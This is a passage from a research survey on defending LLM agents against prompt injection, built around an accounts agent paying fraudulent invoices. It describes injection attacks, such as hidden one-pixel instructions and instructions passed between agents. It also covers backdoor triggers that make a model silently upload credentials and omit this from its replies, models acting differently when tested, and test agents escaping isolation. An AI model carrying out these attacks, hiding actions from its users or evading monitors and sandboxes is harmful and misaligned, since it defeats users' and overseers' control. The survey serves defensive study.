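Progent and DRIFT limit what the agent may do, and ROPE blocks a sensitive argument whose value comes from untrusted content. Attack success stayed low for all three, even on the most open tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute part of this to Progent and DRIFT permitting only read-only tools for many tasks with open actions. That restriction prevents the agent from carrying out the attacker's request, and often the user's as well.

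The figures for tasks with open actions come from only four tasks and 24 attack cases, so 8.3% is two successes. With another agent, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, five of the 24 attacks got past Progent.

### What happens on open-ended work

AgentDojo understates how much restrictive policies hinder agents, because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan as it goes. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. Each also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail.

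The table gives their results with GPT-4o as the agent, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool results that look like attacks | 60.0% | 27.2% |
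| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Relies on training | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates a policy during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then has a model review departures | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program before reading any data | 0.0% | 0.0% |

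Every defence that kept attack success below 5% also completed at least two-fifths less work than the undefended agent. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but became essential later. CaMeL's perfect security score means little because it completed no tasks with any of the four main models. It could not write a finished program for work that it had yet to discover.

Progent was designed to adapt, but it made mistakes when assigning permissions among more than 30 tools. These mistakes accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Results were better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent still completed only 25.0% of tasks with Progent, compared with 51.7% undefended.

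The test puts these defences at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, while CaMeL and Progent can both ask a person when a rule blocks something. The results therefore describe unattended work. CaMeL also needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, according to Ma and colleagues, who left it out of their own AgentDyn tests for that reason.

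Ma and colleagues' results for ROPE suggest that a written rule need not reduce task completion so much. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of AgentDyn's tasks under ROPE and 46.7% without it, and rewritten attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so these figures need independent confirmation. On an invoice, ROPE has the same limitation as CaMeL's labels, because it must either block every amount that a supplier writes or let the inflated one through.

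Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS also preserved nearly all of the undefended agent's performance on AgentDyn, by having a model judge doubtful actions. This is some evidence that the intention behind an open-ended task is easier to recognise in a particular case than to write down beforehand. But in that test, too, most of the attacks called for actions unrelated to the task.

### An experiment that would settle the point

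A decisive test would confine the attacker to actions that the policy permits. The experimenters could write pairs of invoices in which both lead to the same tool call, such as a payment of $1,900 to Harbour Paper, but the buyer agreed to the price in one case and the supplier invented the agreement in the other. People who had not seen the invoices would write the policies. The attacker could rewrite the covering note after each failure, as in AutoDojo.

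A policy that examines only the tool and its arguments has to treat both invoices in a pair alike, as with Zhang and colleagues' identical approval records. If it allows a share p of the pairs,

attack success rate + share of honest invoices refused = p + (1 − p) = 1.

No ceiling can lower this total, but a policy that also checks the firm's records could, and so could a judge. With 400 pairs, the experimenters could measure each rate to within about five percentage points.

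The pairs of invoices should come in three groups. In the first, the firm's order system records the true price. In the second, the evidence is somewhere nobody would think to name in a rule, like the visitor log in the plumber's case. In the third, the agent can't access any evidence that distinguishes the two invoices, so if a method beats chance on this group, the test is flawed.

If written policies matched the judge in the first two groups, the defenders of fixed limits would be right that firms mainly need to connect their policies to better records. If the judge did well only in the second group, it would be worth using for cases that nobody foresaw. If the rewritten covering notes deceived the judge there as often as they deceived the agent, neither method would protect the firm, and it would have to obtain the missing evidence before letting the agent pay.

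## When dividing an agent into compartments helps and when it does not

A firm that cannot write an exact policy for its agent can still divide the agent's work among several parts, so that no single part has enough power to do harm if an attacker deceives it. Ordinary software has used such divisions for decades, and much of the advice on agents recommends them. Researchers disagree about how much protection they provide when one part can pass a false conclusion to the next.

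### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Much of this advice repeats the warning in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker whose text reaches an agent with all three can trick it into reading the data and sending it out. A single tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had all three. It could read public comments from anyone, open the owner's private projects and publish proposed changes. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but Willison warns that they can't do this for users who connect tools from different suppliers.

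Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the warning to cover actions such as payments. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, if in one session it needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive data or systems, and change state or communicate externally. Meta shows how an email assistant can avoid combining all three. It can read mail only from trusted senders, work without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch which of these abilities it has during a session if it can't switch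 back. For example, it may browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with both properties can read hostile text and change things, so it may do harm even without access to private data.

Of the five attacks on the accounts agent, only the theft of the ledger needs all three of Willison's original ingredients. The substituted account and the inflated invoice need hostile text and a payment. Meta's rule covers payments because the payment software is a sensitive system, so a person would have to supervise the accounts agent. The slanted report needs only hostile text and a manager who believes it, and Meta says its rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response.

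McKerchar observes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post for the security company Sophos, that companies' agents often have all three powers at once. Giving the powers to separate agents doesn't help if one agent can direct the others. Willison describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page with instructions in one-pixel type led the main agent to collect passwords and code. The main agent then sent them out by having a second agent open a malicious website in a browser.

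### How OpenSSH divides its work

OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a remote computer, is a standard example of a division that works. Its server has to check passwords, prove the computer's identity with a secret key and start sessions for any user, so all of it used to run with administrator privileges. A bug in the code that unpacked messages from strangers could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine.

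*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the server into two processes. A worker process handles everything that arrives over the network. Before login, it has no special privileges and can access only an empty folder in place of the file system. A second process, the monitor, keeps the privileges and accepts only a short list of requests from the worker, in a fixed order.

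1. The worker may ask once for the numbers it needs to set up encryption, and once for a signature made with the secret key.
2. It may then ask whether a username is valid.
3. It may then ask the monitor to check a password or another proof of identity.

If the worker makes any other request, the monitor shuts down. The monitor also limits its replies, returning a signature but never the key, and confirming or rejecting a single password without revealing the password file.

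After the split, about two-thirds of the code ran without privileges, and logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. The design would have limited the damage from several earlier bugs, and it did so for some that nobody knew about when Provos and colleagues wrote it. MIT's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH* report that OpenSSH still uses the same basic design. An attacker who captures the worker can send spam from the server or try to log in as someone else, though most of those login attempts could have been made from outside anyway.

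The notes also explain that the monitor has to create the random challenge a user signs to prove their identity, because a captured worker could otherwise replay an old challenge and its signature. The monitor decides whom to admit from facts it holds itself. If it relied on the worker to report that a user had passed, an attacker who captured the worker could log in as anyone.

MIT adds that OpenSSH is unusually easy to divide, because its connections are largely independent and it has only a few privileged resources. An agent that works with email, a ledger, contracts and payments has many more such resources.

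### Six ways to divide an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns, including Willison's two-model design and the program-writing design that CaMeL uses.

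| Pattern | How it restricts outside text | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Word a request so that the model chooses the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format | Falsify the answer about that document |
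| Two models | The model that reads outside text has no tools | Falsify the values it returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads any outside data | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. If a file contains instructions to send other files to an attacker, an undivided agent might follow them. In the divided version, one model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, and another model then writes the email. Instructions in a malicious file can at most cause that file to be marked as an invoice, which its author could also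 achieve by writing a real invoice.

The same pattern would make the accounts agent's weekly report harder to slant. If a separate model scores each supplier from that supplier's own emails, a dishonest supplier can't lower a rival's score, but it can still raise its own. If it deserves 5 out of 10 and its rival deserves 7, flattery that raises the 5 to a 9 still leads the manager to see the wrong supplier at the top. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit for résumé screening, where a malicious résumé can improve its own ranking but can't discredit other candidates.

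Some patterns protect less than they seem to because tools that are harmless separately can be combined to do damage. If an agent commits in advance to using only the commands that find and move files, malicious instructions in a file may still cause it to find confidential documents and move them to a public drive. The patterns also make agents less useful. For example, an agent that queries a database but never sees the results can't tell whether they answer the user's question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

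### Why one bit can be too many

A reader that answers only "yes" or "no" about each document gives an attacker one bit per document. That is enough for a serious attack if the bit is itself the decision. Let M be the set of messages that the reader may send, and L(m) the loss if the rest of the system acts on message m when it is false. An attacker who controls the reader will choose the most damaging message, so

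greatest loss = max L(m), taken over all m in M.

A narrower channel makes M smaller, but it reduces the greatest loss only if it removes the most damaging messages. An attacker gains nothing by capturing Bernstein's image converter, even though its channel is very wide.

| What crosses between the parts | Size | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in 24-bit colour | 24 million bits | The user sees the wrong picture |
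| Whether a file is an invoice | 1 bit | The accounts department receives an irrelevant file |
| Whether to pay a $1,900 invoice for $1,100 of goods | 1 bit | The firm loses $800 |
| Which of two suppliers should get a $400,000 contract | 1 bit | The worse supplier gets the contract |

Ten approvals a day amount to ten bits, but with a limit of $2,000 each they can release $20,000.

A one-bit answer may also allow more than its designer intended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that uses a classifier to reject questions unrelated to furniture. If a user asks about sofas and requests something else in the same message, a single "yes" from the classifier lets both through.

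The accounts firm could copy OpenSSH by letting the reader send only an order number. As in Clark and Wilson's model, the payment software would take everything else from the firm's own records and pay each order once. An attacker who controlled the reader could then choose only among debts the firm really owes. The division helps because the attack needs both hostile text and control over the amount. These are now in separate compartments, and the only thing that passes between them is an order number, which is checked. The plumber's repair has no order to look up, so either the amount or the approval has to pass between the compartments, and the plumber can influence both.

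Other tasks need all the powers together. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to answer a stranger's email with the information it asks for, using the user's recent mail. The model that drafts the reply needs both the stranger's request and the private mail, and the reply goes back to the stranger. A hidden instruction could make the model look for other secrets and encode them in invisible characters. Isolating the planner does not prevent this, because reading, searching and replying are all steps in the legitimate plan.

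A fixed reply format can sometimes make such a task safe enough to automate. If a supplier asks which of its invoices the firm has paid, software could reply with only the dates and amounts of the firm's payments to that supplier, without a model writing any text. If the supplier asks why a payment was late, it needs a written answer, which a person would have to check.

### A reviewer that reads the same text

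Adding a second agent to review the first helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is fooled by one fraudulent invoice in ten. If their errors are independent, one in 100 fools both. If the same invoices fool both, the rate stays at one in ten and the reviewer adds nothing. Separation of duty has the same weakness when one model fills several roles.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens after a reviewer fails. They built a chain of four components. A Supervisor, which is fixed code, passes each task along. A Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

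The Executor could also apply two checks of its own before acting. It required a signed approval valid for one task and one use, and it compared the requested action with a written policy.

In the first attack, a script replaced the Validator and used the real signing key to approve everything, so the review failed every time by design. The second attack was a real injection, in which a document falsely claimed that another agent had already approved the task.

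| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |
| False approval, with a filter before the Validator | On | 0% | 7.4% |

Without the filter, the false approval never led the Validator to accept an unsafe task, but it made the Validator so strict that it rejected about half of the legitimate ones. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is within the variation between runs. The filter, another call to the same model, removed the false claims, which let through most of the legitimate tasks that had been wrongly rejected. With the filter, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor's checks stopped them.

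Safin and colleagues also tested each of the two checks alone against the replaced Validator. The policy check stopped every unsafe task, but the signature check stopped none because the attacker had the key. A signature can prove which component approved an action, but not that the action is safe.

The policy worked because it checked only the requested action and the data that action would affect, not the documents. For the same reason, it can't stop a harmful action that it permits. Safin and colleagues derived the main policy from the same labels they used to score the results, so its perfect record shows only that the Executor enforced it. They repeated the attacks with a policy written by hand without the labels, and it also stopped every unsafe task. But that policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, so the test included no case like the inflated invoice. The injection was also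 conspicuous, and a subtler one might deceive the Validator more often and make it reject fewer legitimate tasks.

### Instructions that pass from one agent to another

Dividing work among agents can also create a weakness that none of them has alone. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent, the orchestrator, to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator had a second agent fetch the applicants' records from a database and a third send the message. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

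CaMeL kept the planted text away from the planners of the first two agents, and their plans did not change. The orchestrator then put the summary in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next.

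The problem is provably general. Suppose users can ask any agent in the system to put the result of one tool call into its next call. If the system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request can let outside text change an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure alone.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and another for data, which the planner can use only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. In the example, the third agent's planner would receive "Send this summary to Julie" and the name of a variable.

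Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems of several agents and ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
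| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that defeated the individually protected agents all used boundary laundering. An attacker who aimed at the boundary would probably succeed more often, because the benchmark adapts its attack goals from a test of single agents.

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 points and 0.85 points. A firm that already accepts the loss from CaMeL therefore gives up little more by extending it across agents.

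These tests used no policies on what data may go into a tool call, so untrusted data could still change the contents of a planned message or affect which planned steps ran (branch steering). If the accounts firm used one agent to read invoices and another to pay them, multi-CaMeL would prevent the second agent from following instructions in an invoice. The $1,900 would still arrive through the data channel, correctly labelled as the supplier's figure, and the firm would have to decide whether to accept it.

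### Deception that outlasts a session

Meta's rule treats a new session as a fresh start because its context is empty. But an agent that keeps notes can carry a deception from one session to the next. Suppose the accounts agent reads email on Monday without the power to pay, then pays bills on Tuesday without reading email. On Monday, a supplier's false claim leads it to note that the buyer has agreed to a price of $1,900. On Tuesday, it trusts the note and pays. Neither session had all three powers, but the two together did. Lampson's rule against memory between calls would prevent this.

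Something similar can happen within one long session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software periodically has a model replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

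An instruction injected during one request can defeat a defence that derives its policy from the user's latest message. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request because the agent then completed 68% of later tasks, compared with 12% under a policy fixed at the start. In one case, a user asked about spending in March, and a bank transaction contained an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment. The summary then listed the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy permitted exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

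Summaries by leading models usually flagged such instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged false information. In another test, the user had said which account to use for the rent, and an attacker's notice simply stated a different one. When the user later asked to pay the rent, policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

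Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. If the system sees only text, with no reliable sign of who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records will also accept at least 85% of forgeries. If the forgeries are written exactly like genuine records, the distance is 0 and the system will accept both at the same rate.

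Their remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different texts to read.

1. When the user sends a message, software attaches a cryptographic tag that an attacker can't forge.
2. At compaction, trusted software copies the user's tagged messages word for word and records their order. A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
3. Before each new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and that no message is missing. It passes only the user's own messages to the policy writer. If a check fails, the agent may take no action.

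An attacker can make the gate refuse but can't add a payee. All three checks are necessary. An attacker could forge a message without the tags, replay an old one without the recorded order, or leave out a cancellation without the check for missing messages. In 40 test runs under attack with the gate in place, no attacker's action succeeded. The gate also withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it.

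The gate protects what the user has said. If the user lets the invoice set the amount, Fei and colleagues prove that the earlier bound still applies unless the firm can authenticate the invoice's source. Authentication would not catch an approved supplier who overcharges, because the invoice's source is genuine. Text the user pastes in also counts as the user's own.

Compaction can also remove a rule meant to restrain the agent. In an example from *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a user tells an agent not to delete a project's release files until a check has succeeded. Comments and logs then fill the context, and the software drops or weakens the instruction before the agent starts to clean up. When Santos-Grueiro replayed real agent histories under increasing pressure for space, rules in a protected part of the context survived, while rules stored as ordinary conversation could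 disappear. The loss did not by itself make the model misbehave, and the model proposed no unsafe actions in 90 trials of behaviour. The accounts firm would still be safer enforcing an order such as "pay nothing to Harbour Paper until the dispute is over" in its payment software than leaving it in the conversation.

### An experiment on divided agents

Existing tests mostly compare a divided agent with an undefended one, so they don't reveal which feature of the division provides the protection. Researchers could build four versions of the accounts agent from the same model and give them the same invoices, half of them dishonest:

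- one agent reads the invoices and pays them;
- one agent reads each invoice and sends "approve" or "reject" to the payment software;
- a second agent also reads the invoice and must agree;
- the reading agent sends only an order number, and the payment software looks up the rest.

The attacker would know each design and rewrite the covering note after every failure. Some invoices, like the plumber's bill, should have no purchase order, and the fourth version would hold these for a person to review. The researchers would report how much money was lost, how many honest invoices were refused and how many invoices were held.

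If the second version lost as much as the first, moving the decision across a boundary would have added nothing. The third version would measure how often the two agents make the same mistakes. If each agent missed one dishonest invoice in ten and their errors were independent, both would miss about ten out of 1,000. That number would be close to 100 if they made nearly all the same mistakes, and firms should then spend on independent records instead of more reviewers. The fourth version should lose almost nothing, so the number of invoices it held would show how much of the firm's work can be divided safely.

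Each version should run twice, once with the agent's notes deleted every night and once with them kept. If losses rose only when the agent kept its notes, a firm could fix the problem by checking what the agent carries from one day to the next.

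## Does it matter whether the data or the model is corrupted?

Most of the tests so far have used a model that would pay correctly if nobody lied to it. A firm that downloads or rents a model can't be sure that its model would do the same. The accounts agent might make a bad payment for any of three reasons.

- **Hostile text in the context.** An email deceives a sound model. If the firm deletes the email and starts again, the problem is gone.
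- **A hidden trigger in the weights.** Someone has trained the model to behave normally until it meets a certain date, phrase or other sign, and then to do harm. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Clearing the context doesn't remove it.
- **A goal the developer did not intend.** Suppose training rewarded the model for closing invoices, and it learned to pay disputed bills because that closes them. This needs no attacker and could affect any invoice.

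Researchers disagree about whether defences against hostile text also work against the other two.

### The same refusal, whatever the cause

Mellafe Zuvic argues that the cause of the corruption doesn't matter at the boundary. Whether an email or a backdoor leads a model to request a payment to a thief's account, ScopeGate receives the same call and refuses it under the same rule.

This is useful because refusing a payment is much easier than finding a backdoor. Scanners and safer file formats can catch some model files that contain malicious code, but Mellafe Zuvic considers detecting a trigger in the weights an open research problem. The firm can block the thief's account without solving that problem. But ScopeGate doesn't repair the model or restrict what it writes to a user, so a corrupted model could still slant the weekly report.

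The argument also applies to the limit on payment losses, except that whether the data or the model is corrupted may affect how long a fraud goes unnoticed. An agent deceived by corrupted data may list a fraudulent payment in its weekly report, whereas an agent with a corrupted model may leave it out. Checking the bank's own statements every day would remove this difference.

### Triggers trained into agents

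In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a trigger into two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming tasks by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. One version had a system date before 2026. The other had a 2026 date and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The assistant's written replies were the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload.

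The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 with the trigger date.

| Training data | Correct tool call, ordinary date | Upload, ordinary date | Upload, trigger date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copies only | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean and poisoned copies | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

None of the poisoned model's replies mentioned the upload. The model had learned to omit it in training, since the original model mentioned the same upload in over 90% of its replies when the upload appeared in its context. About 97% of the uploads accompanied the command the user wanted, which makes them harder to notice.

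Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the poisoning. Across 18 of them, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored about the same on average as the original. The smaller model's poisoned versions scored about six points lower, but a buyer might attribute the drop to ordinary retraining.

In 161 training runs, the smaller model never learned the trigger from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, but it often did from about 1,000 or more. Adding clean conversations did not prevent this. A model's publisher could plant such a trigger, and so could anyone who redistributes a compressed copy.

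In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in material the agent reads while working. They trained a shop assistant on about 4,000 clean examples plus some poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples, the agent leaked customer data in 97% of triggered tasks, but with 40 it never leaked any. A more heavily poisoned version still leaked in over 90% of tasks after further training on thousands of clean examples.

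Hostile text can also become a trigger. Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a larger one at work. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions where the larger agent would read them, then trained the small agent on recordings that included cases in which the larger one had obeyed. The small agent obeyed the same text in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of web tasks before this training, and in 100% and 92% afterwards. Clearing the context could have removed the original injection, but it would not remove the behavior the small agent had learned from it.

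Monitors that inspect an agent's actions performed very differently in the two studies. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen each command and a language model to review those it rated most dangerous. This caught every upload in a test of 10,007 commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. In Boisvert and colleagues' shop tasks, the trained agent leaked data every time, even with either of two ready-made monitors in place.

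The difference is probably due in part to the harmful actions tested. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one upload command, which looks suspicious in almost any setting. The agent in Boisvert and colleagues' study handled customer data as part of its job, so a tool call containing that data stood out less. An extra payment to an approved supplier would be even harder to detect.

### What labels miss

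Information-flow control depends more on an uncorrupted model than a payment limit does. Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, assume that the language models, the developer's instructions and the user's messages are all trustworthy. Labels record where data came from, so they can't show that a corrupted planner has turned a clean request into a bad plan.

Suppose the manager types "Pay Harbour Paper's latest invoice" and the planner writes

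```
pay("account 5518", 1900)
```

where account 5518 belongs to a thief. The planner has read only trusted text, so both values count as trusted, and the call has the label

T ⊔ T = T.

A policy that requires only trusted values would allow the payment. A policy that requires the account to come from the ledger would block it, as would the payment software's approved list.

Labels for secrecy can fail in the same way. The policies that Kolluri and colleagues proposed let an agent send data to someone who isn't on the data's list of readers if the agent decided to do so in a trusted context. This exception is there because a manager may legitimately ask for such a transfer, but it also lets a corrupted planner email the ledger to a stranger. Without the exception, the ledger's label would stop the email, but not the one-bit leaks from CaMeL that Garby and colleagues described.

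CaMeL's planner never reads outside text, so a trigger phrase in an invoice can't activate a backdoor in it. The phrase could still affect the quarantined model, which might then return a false amount. If the trigger were a date in the developer's instructions, it would reach the planner directly, and a filter can't remove a trigger nobody knows about.

A corrupted model could mislead a monitor such as KAIROS by disguising a value, for example by rewriting ledger entries as invented product codes. In that case, Hempel and colleagues guarantee only confinement. An uncorrupted model might also disguise a value if it followed instructions in an email. CaMeL's interpreter is better suited to this problem because a value keeps its label when the program rewrites it.

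As long as the isolation holds, confinement still forces every payment through the software that enforces the approved list and the limits. But a capable model with a wrong goal may look for ways around the isolation. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached outside systems from an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 agents took part and that agents joined in even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

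This means that a firm can't assume the boundary will hold when the model behind it is good at finding software flaws, though it doesn't refute the argument that a boundary blocks a forbidden call whatever caused it.

### A model that can choose its moment

Suppose the accounts agent has a trigger phrase that appears in one ordinary email in 10,000, and it steals 99.7% of the time when it reads the phrase. Its average rate of theft would look excellent, at about 0.01% per email, but an attacker who knows the phrase would need to send only one or two emails to make it steal.

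Random testing would probably miss the trigger. The chance that at least one of 1,000 test emails contains the phrase is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If the trigger is a future date, no number of tests with today's date will reveal it.

Attackers also choose their words when they try to deceive a sound model, but testers can imitate them by rewriting an email until it works. With a trigger, testers may get no partial success to build on. Pallakonda and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, can expose poisoning even without the trigger. At the highest setting, the poisoned models attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of cases, while a model trained only on clean data never did in 12,000 trials across the settings. But the researchers knew which command to look for, and a firm testing a downloaded model would not.

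A model with a wrong goal may not need a fixed trigger to misbehave. If it can distinguish a test from real work, it could pay invoices correctly during the test and incorrectly afterwards. Good results on past invoices would then be weak evidence about future ones, even if the firm had tested thousands.

### Which guarantees survive

The four views depend on the model to different degrees. The table lists what each is meant to secure and how well that works against each source of corruption.

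| View | Hostile text | Hidden trigger | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the model: no forbidden calls, and losses below the ceiling | Holds if the isolation holds | Holds if the isolation holds | Holds if the isolation holds, but the model may look for gaps |
| Protect judgement: irrelevant text changes no decision | Not yet achieved | Fails if the added text contains the trigger | Can hold even if every decision is bad |
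| Control data: outside text adds no step to a plan | Holds | Holds, but a date or request may trigger a bad plan | Holds, but the plan may already be bad |
| Judge each action: fewer harmful actions, with no guarantee | Works in many tests | Worked against one kind of upload | Tried on past records |

Judgement integrity can survive a wrong goal and still be of little use, because an agent that pays every disputed bill is perfectly consistent.

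If the judge and the agent run on the same poisoned model and the trigger is a date, both may fail on the same day. Using models from different developers should make this less likely, though two developers might train on the same poisoned data. The evidence on wrong goals comes from OpenAI, which ran its automatic reviewer on records from July and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the agents had not been working under that reviewer, so they had no reason to try to evade it.

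### Testing controls against a wrong goal

Researchers could test whether controls that work against corrupted data also work against a corrupted model by building three accounting agents from one base model. The first would be uncorrupted but receive fraudulent invoices. The second would have a hidden trigger, and the third would be trained to send as much money as possible to one approved supplier. A separate team would train the last two so that the testers wouldn't know the trigger or the favoured supplier.

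The researchers could test containment without the model. Experts who knew the whole design would write the tool calls themselves and try to exceed $20,000 a day or reach a forbidden address. If they failed, the limits would probably also hold against a model no better than they were at finding gaps. The researchers would need to repeat the test as models improve. OpenAI says it is investing in using its own models to continuously test its isolation against simulated attacks.

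Systems that control data need a test that pairs a clean request from the manager with a corrupted planner and measures how many harmful plans the policies block. Existing AgentDojo results provide little evidence about corrupted planners, because the benchmark's attacks come from outside text.

To test the judge, the researchers could give it honest payments mixed with equal numbers of harmful ones from the deceived agent and the agent with the wrong goal. If the judge caught 95% of the deceived agent's harmful payments and 60% of the other agent's, firms could not rely on published attack success rates to predict how well it would restrain a model with a wrong goal. The researchers should tell some of the agents that a judge will review their payments, since a model that knows this may explain its payments differently.

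Pallakonda and colleagues propose a broader stress test that varies the context, the tools and the temperature, and pushes harder wherever the model's behaviour begins to change. It would assess what the model does instead of what it reports. They say that how to build such a test is an open question. Even a good test would have to use goals that researchers had deliberately trained into the model, and these may be easier to detect than goals that arise by accident. The test could therefore identify controls that are unsafe to rely on, but a control that passed might still miss accidental goals.
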